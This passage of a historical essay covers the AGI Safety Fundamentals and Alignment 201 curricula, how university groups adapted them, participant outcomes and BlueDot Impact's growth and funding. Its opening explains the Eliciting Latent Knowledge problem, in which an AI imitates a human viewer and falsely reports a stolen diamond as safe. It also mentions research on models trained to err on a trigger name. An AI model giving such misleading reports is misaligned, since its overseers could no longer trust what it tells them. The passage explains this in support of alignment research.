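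They could try training the system to answer questions by showing it many situations, asking each time whether the diamond was there, and rewarding correct answers. But they can only grade an answer when they know the truth themselves, and in those cases two different strategies would get the same reward. The system might report what its own model contains, or it might predict what a person watching the camera would believe and say that.

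The habits produce different answers only when the camera is wrong. After the theft, an honest system says the diamond is gone, while one that imitates the viewer says it is safe. If the owners unknowingly included such a theft in the training, they would mark the honest answer wrong. A second camera would help until a thief fooled that one too. As with the green doors in the maze, a rule that fits all the training examples fails on the case that matters.

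The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions in early 2022, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Ngo had suggested writing a proposal as a capstone project in the introductory course, and BlueDot Impact's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* includes the competition among the track's readings. It also lists an ARC paper, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which came out in November 2022, a month after the curriculum. A commenter asked which "heuristic arguments report" one of the exercises referred to without a link. It was probably this paper, so Ngo may have planned for it.

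Later research has made some progress on simpler cases. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" was in the prompt. They found that probes, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. This is encouraging, but the researchers created the errors themselves and, unlike the vault's owners, knew the right answers.

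### The objection about human values

One commenter, new to alignment, asked Ngo why a field devoted to aligning AI with human values gave so little attention to decades of scientific research on those values. To the commenter, alignment courses seemed to treat the human side of the problem as trivial.

Ngo replied that most people in the field expect the hardest part to be aligning an AI system robustly with any goal at all. He thought AGI would understand human values very well, along with many other concepts, and that the problem was to control which of those concepts motivated it. The commenter objected that aligning AI with one human goal seemed to be only about 2% of the way to aligning it with everyone's goals in a way that prevents catastrophe, and asked how researchers could check an AI system's understanding of values if they lacked a good understanding themselves.

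On the first point, Ngo distinguished between narrow alignment, which aims for AI that people can control, and ambitious alignment, which aims for AI that they could trust to steer the world. Researchers who achieved narrow alignment could use the resulting systems to help with ambitious alignment. Narrow alignment requires qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, which Ngo thought were close enough to common sense that studying them deeply would add little. He also argued that modern systems can infer human values from their enormous range of training text, without a special set of examples.

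This answers the worry about training data well. It is less convincing about checking, where Ngo said only that hardly anyone was aiming for provable guarantees. People can want good evidence without demanding proof, and the diamond example shows why it might be hard to get. His plan also depends on whoever controls the first narrowly aligned systems choosing to use them for everyone's benefit, which is partly a governance question.

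### The planned discussion course

Ngo intended Alignment 201 mainly for independent reading at first. He planned a small pilot, after which the organisers would probably turn it into a course with discussion groups. There is no sign that either took place. A commenter who asked when a discussion course would run got no reply. When BlueDot Impact advertised the February 2023 round in *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, it described the introductory alignment course and promised a governance course, but didn't mention Alignment 201. BlueDot Impact later recorded some of the readings for a podcast, where it called Alignment 201 a course, but this doesn't show that any cohort met.

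Some demand for a follow-up course remained. A commenter on *How educational courses help build fields* considered starting a less introductory course on conceptual alignment, partly because BlueDot Impact had dropped agent foundations. It would have had two meetings a week, one for the readings and one for participants to try out their own ideas.

BlueDot Impact's *Alignment 201* now presents the curriculum as nine numbered units for self-study. The three tracks are units 6, 7 and 8, so a reader who follows the numbers will do all three instead of choosing one. Most of the units are lists of titles, without the explanations that accompany the 2023 introductory readings. The last unit is still called "Literature Review or Project Proposal", but it has no readings or instructions, only a message of congratulations and a certificate for anyone who creates an account.

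## What the 2022 participants did next, and the program's place in the talent pipeline

Most people who finished the alignment course in spring 2022 were not ready for a research job. They had spent a few hours a week on it for about two months, and it had not taught them to write code or run experiments. The organisers wanted people who had read a popular book or some blog posts about AI risk to learn enough to choose a next step, which for many would be a research training program.

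### Between popular introductions and research training

Several such programs existed in 2022. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a bootcamp called MLAB that taught machine learning to good software engineers. AI Safety Camp put participants into teams to work on a research project. MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, paired each participant with an established alignment researcher.

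The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran MATS. Its ideal applicant for summer 2022 had technical research experience, strong motivation, and an understanding of the field equivalent to having completed AGI Safety Fundamentals. Scholars began with four weeks of online reading and discussion, about ten hours a week, then spent two weeks on a trial research project with their mentor. If that went well, they moved to Berkeley for eight weeks of full-time research. They received $6,000 after the trial and another $16,000 at the end.

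SERI thought mentors' time limited MATS, and would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one. AGI Safety Fundamentals could be less selective and make offers to three quarters of its applicants, because a facilitator only needed to know half the readings. One of the MATS mentors that summer was Evan Hubinger, who had led a cohort in the trial round of AGI Safety Fundamentals.

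SERI's entry requirement is better evidence of the course's standing than anything the organisers wrote about it. However, SERI was not fully independent of the course, because its members had helped design the governance curriculum. SERI also accepted equivalent knowledge, so an applicant could have done the reading independently instead of taking the course.

*How to upskill in AI Safety after AGISF* described the course as the widely accepted start of the pipeline, but said the route from there to useful work was unclear. MATS and MLAB had few places because mentors were scarce. The post suggested that field-builders run more programs on the course's model, using existing advanced materials, and expected almost any group format to work much better than studying alone.

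Alignment 201 was one attempt to help people at this stage. It eventually got discussion groups in a different program, MATS. Scholars there worked through the course together during the remote training phase in summer 2023, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*.

*A visualization of some orgs in the AI safety pipeline*, by Aman Patel and a collaborator, charts the route into the field from introductory programs to professional research. A commenter objected that the chart left out universities, where most AI safety researchers had done their early research, often on other subjects. The commenter kept meeting undergraduates who thought they would probably have to drop out to work on AI safety. Patel's collaborator added a note about academic programs. The omission also matters for judging the course, because a participant who started a doctorate in 2022 could still have been years from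 a full-time safety job in 2024.

### How local groups reused the course

Ngo's curriculum was public, so anyone could run a version of it. *We did AGISF's 8-week course in 3 days* describes a group of about five people who covered seven weeks of the alignment readings over a weekend in June 2022. They skimmed the readings and spent about twice as long reading as talking. They did not understand everything deeply, but all of them got what they wanted from it. At Oxford, 65 people signed up for the student group's version, in 11 cohorts, according to *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*.

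The largest documented example from 2022 is the introductory fellowship that students at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran in autumn. The two universities had shared one weekly reading group of about 15 people. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that within three months the organisers had attracted over 230 applicants to the fellowship and enrolled about 130 of them in 13 groups. They advertised alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem and asked students in advanced mathematics and computer science classes to recommend the fellowship to friends.

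The Harvard and MIT organisers also extended Ngo's seven 90-minute discussions to ten weekly two-hour meetings. They provided food and printed copies of the readings, and had everyone read during the meeting instead of at home. They found that people understood the texts better and had much better discussions. When the groups that met early in the week got little out of a reading, the organisers tried to find a clearer one before the other groups met.

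Nearly all the facilitators had done research on the subject they were teaching, which was far from true of those on the online course. Even so, only about 60 of the 130 fellows were still attending when the organisers wrote their update near the end of term. Many more dropped out at MIT, where the program had started later and had no office to meet in. The organisers also blamed the order of the readings. Many fellows liked the recent interpretability research best, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had left.

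In a comment on the update, an organiser at the University of Southern California described mixing Ngo's curriculum with a more practical course, ML Safety Scholars. Students seemed to prefer the practical material, particularly the coding assignments. The organiser still thought Ngo's readings made the better case that AGI could threaten humanity, although a good number of members remained unconvinced.

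The Harvard and MIT organisers considered Ngo's curriculum far better than anything they could have written from scratch. Reusing it still took a lot of work. Over a dozen people each spent more than ten hours a week on the groups' activities, which also included two retreats and a new office. The organisers later refined their version with Ngo's help, cut it to eight meetings and published it on the program's website, as they explained in *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is still an eight-week reading group with no work assigned outside the meetings.

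### Founding BlueDot Impact

Dewi Erwan, Jamie Bernardi and Will Saunter founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022. Bernardi had studied physics at Cambridge, at the same college as Saunter, and then worked for two years as a machine learning engineer, training software to recognise sounds such as breaking glass. He left that job with a grant to continue research on AI systems that ask a human for help when they predict an action will cause harm. He planned to run the courses alongside this research and then do a doctorate, but the courses soon took most of his time.

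The founders left EA Cambridge to work only on courses. When they announced their new organisation, BlueDot Impact, they argued that many people already had the skills and interest to work on important problems but needed support to change careers. They thought that several weeks of study with others in the same position, and a look at the jobs available, would make these people more likely to switch. BlueDot Impact also took over the alternative protein course.

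Some readers of the announcement disliked the name because another project called BlueDot already worked on biosecurity (preventing dangerous disease outbreaks). Erwan replied that the team had discussed the problem with advisers and that BlueDot Impact was an education project covering many subjects. That defence weakened in 2023, when BlueDot Impact began teaching biosecurity as well.

Bernardi did not name the source of the seed grant, but the grant was probably the $2,009,000 for general support that Good Ventures lists as recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Good Ventures dates the award to June 2022, two months before the founding, so the founders seem to have arranged the money before they left. The grant was more than ten times what the January alignment track had cost.

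### The 2024 follow-up

Two years after the January 2022 round, BlueDot Impact tried to find out what had happened to the 342 people who had received offers for the alignment course. The team judged from the application forms that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety when they applied. The forms included each person's CV or LinkedIn profile, experience in AI safety and career plans. BlueDot had no equivalent figures for the governance course.

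For the later figure, they searched for each person online, checking LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They also sent a survey in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people were working on AI safety roughly full-time, 105 more than at the start.

BlueDot Impact divided the 105 by what they had written in their applications. 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety and had at least tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, either because they planned to do something else or because they had no career plans.

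BlueDot Impact gave 123 out of 342 as 37%, but it is 36%. A bigger problem is that the 342 includes everyone who was offered a place, not just those who finished. If a quarter of them dropped out and all 123 people now in the field finished, the rate among those who finished would be 48%. But some of the 123 may have left after a week or never started, and their being in the field can hardly be credited to the course. The attendance records are missing, so it is impossible to tell.

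The two counts also come from different evidence, and an application form may leave out things that a later internet search would find. The subtraction is valid only if all 18 stayed in the field. BlueDot Impact did not say whether the 18 had been working full-time, and it did not publish the survey's response rate or its rules for what counted as AI safety work. The team was judging its own course and depended on donors who would care about the result.

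The basic finding is still plausible. A search of public profiles could easily misclassify ten or twenty people, but it is unlikely to misclassify most of 105. Many of the people who received offers in early 2022 were working in the field two years later. It is much less clear how many would have been there without the course.

### How much credit the course deserves

BlueDot Impact had no comparison group, but it could have made a rough one from the about 108 applicants who received no offer. They had filled in the same form, so the team could have searched for them in the same way. The organisers had presumably rejected the applicants they thought least promising, so the comparison would have overstated the course's effect. It would still have been useful, especially with applicants who had only just missed a place. If one in five of the accepted applicants who were not yet in the field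 would have entered it anyway, that would account for about 65 of the 105.

Some participants would surely have gone into AI safety without the course. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, ten months after the round began, and AI safety went from a small specialty to a subject for governments. Bernardi said in 2023 that he had expected it to remain a niche field well into the decade. BlueDot Impact wrote that graduates had far more opportunities by 2024. Someone who already wanted to work on AI safety in January 2022 would have found it easier to get a job two years later, with or without a course. They could also have read Ngo's curriculum for free or joined a local group that used it.

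The 20 people with no earlier interest are therefore the best evidence that the course changed careers. BlueDot Impact compared their old plans with what they did next, read their survey answers, and judged that most of them would not have been in the field otherwise, but then credited the course with all 20. Even these people were curious enough to apply for a course on AI safety, and ChatGPT might have drawn some of them in later even without the course.

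In feedback from summer 2021, participants thought the program had raised their chance of an AI safety career by 10.5 percentage points. The same rise among 342 people would produce about 36 additional careers, more than 20 but far fewer than 105. This is only a rough check on scale, because it applies one group's guesses about themselves to another group.

The alignment track cost about £150,000, so the cost per additional person in the field depends on how many people entered it because of the course.

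| People credited to the course | Cost per person |
|---|---|
| All 105 | About £1,400 |
| 36, from the rise reported in summer 2021 | About £4,200 |
| The 20 with no earlier interest | About £7,500 |
| 15 of those 20 | About £10,000 |

Even £10,000 is less than the $22,000 that a MATS scholar received in 2022, not counting housing, travel and office space. But the two programs served different purposes, and some people needed both. The cost of the course also excludes participants' time and whatever other programs later spent on them.

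The organisers argued that the course had also helped the other 85. In the survey, these people described finding suitable jobs sooner and doing them better. This is plausible, since programs such as MATS expected applicants to know the material already. If the course brought each of the 85 into the field six months earlier, it added more than 42 years of work. But BlueDot Impact did not publish an estimate of the time saved, and people who liked the course were probably more likely to answer the survey.

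A course can also do well on a count of careers by persuading people, whether or not it helped them to judge the subject well. One participant, apparently using the 2023 readings, wanted more counter-arguments to the classic case for AI risk, and thought that some weeks, such as the one on adversarial techniques for overseeing AI systems, were not much use for deciding how large the risk was. The same person became more confident about asking experts questions and better at noticing when they disagreed, but these benefits would not appear in the follow-up unless the person changed jobs.

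The follow-up also doesn't settle the old worry that a course about AGI would lead some people to build it. BlueDot Impact counted the people who went into safety but published no figure for those who went to work on making AI more capable. MATS asked its own alumni, and in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three people who had completed the full program chose "making AI more capable" as a description of their work, although one of them was also working on alignment.

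Nobody outside BlueDot Impact seems to have measured whether introductory courses lead people into the field. Other organisations have published mostly anecdotal evidence. The Oxford group found that at least two people at MLAB in summer 2022 had never come across AI safety before attending its events that spring. ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps in Europe, gave completing a BlueDot Impact course as an example of a suitable first step for its 2026 applicants. This shows that another program values the course, but not that the course changed what its graduates did.

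### BlueDot Impact since 2022

BlueDot Impact taught 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, according to its own history. For the total since then, the history gives more than 10,000 people, while *AGI Strategy*, the page for the organisation's current entry course, gives 12,000. The organisation has 20 staff, plans to grow to 50 within a year, and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026.

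Open Philanthropy paid for most of BlueDot Impact's early growth. It followed the first grant with £300,000 in 2023, according to Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)*, and £3.9 million over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*. Good Ventures also lists a 2025 grant of $25.6 million over three years. The four grants add up to about $33 million. Around that time, BlueDot Impact said it had raised $34 million since 2022, so nearly all its money had come from one funder. The total has since reached $71 million.

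The courses are now shorter and more intensive. BlueDot Impact offers most of them over five days or five weeks, in groups of about eight. It redesigned them after more than 50 interviews with experts, who disagreed about basic strategy. It found that those most worried about malicious users leaned towards central government control of AI, while those most worried about concentrated power preferred to spread AI development widely and make society more resilient.

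BlueDot Impact now also supports people after they finish the course. In 2022, graduates would have had to look to another organisation for this kind of support. BlueDot Impact offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs for the field or start a project in it. Its *Programs* advertises an eight-week, full-time fellowship in San Francisco from February 2027, with flights, housing and food included.

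These plans rest on a target of 100,000 people working full-time on AI safety by 2030. BlueDot Impact gave that target when it announced a scheme to help people start new organisations, and estimated that the field then had about 2,000 people. The estimate suggests that the 2022 result probably doesn't apply to later courses. BlueDot Impact had by then taught about 5,000 people. If 31% of them had entered the field, as 105 of the 342 did, they would have made up about three quarters of everyone in it, which is hard to believe even allowing for recent graduates who had not had time to change jobs. The 2022 participants were probably unusual, since most people who applied for a course on AGI before ChatGPT already had a strong interest in the subject.

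Newcomers also have more places to start now. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, announced a free introduction to AI safety on Coursera. Local groups still borrow BlueDot Impact's materials. For example, AI Safety Montréal, in *AGI Strategy course*, invited applications for a cohort of 10 to 12 people, who would do the reading at home and discuss it on Monday evenings in November and December 2026.
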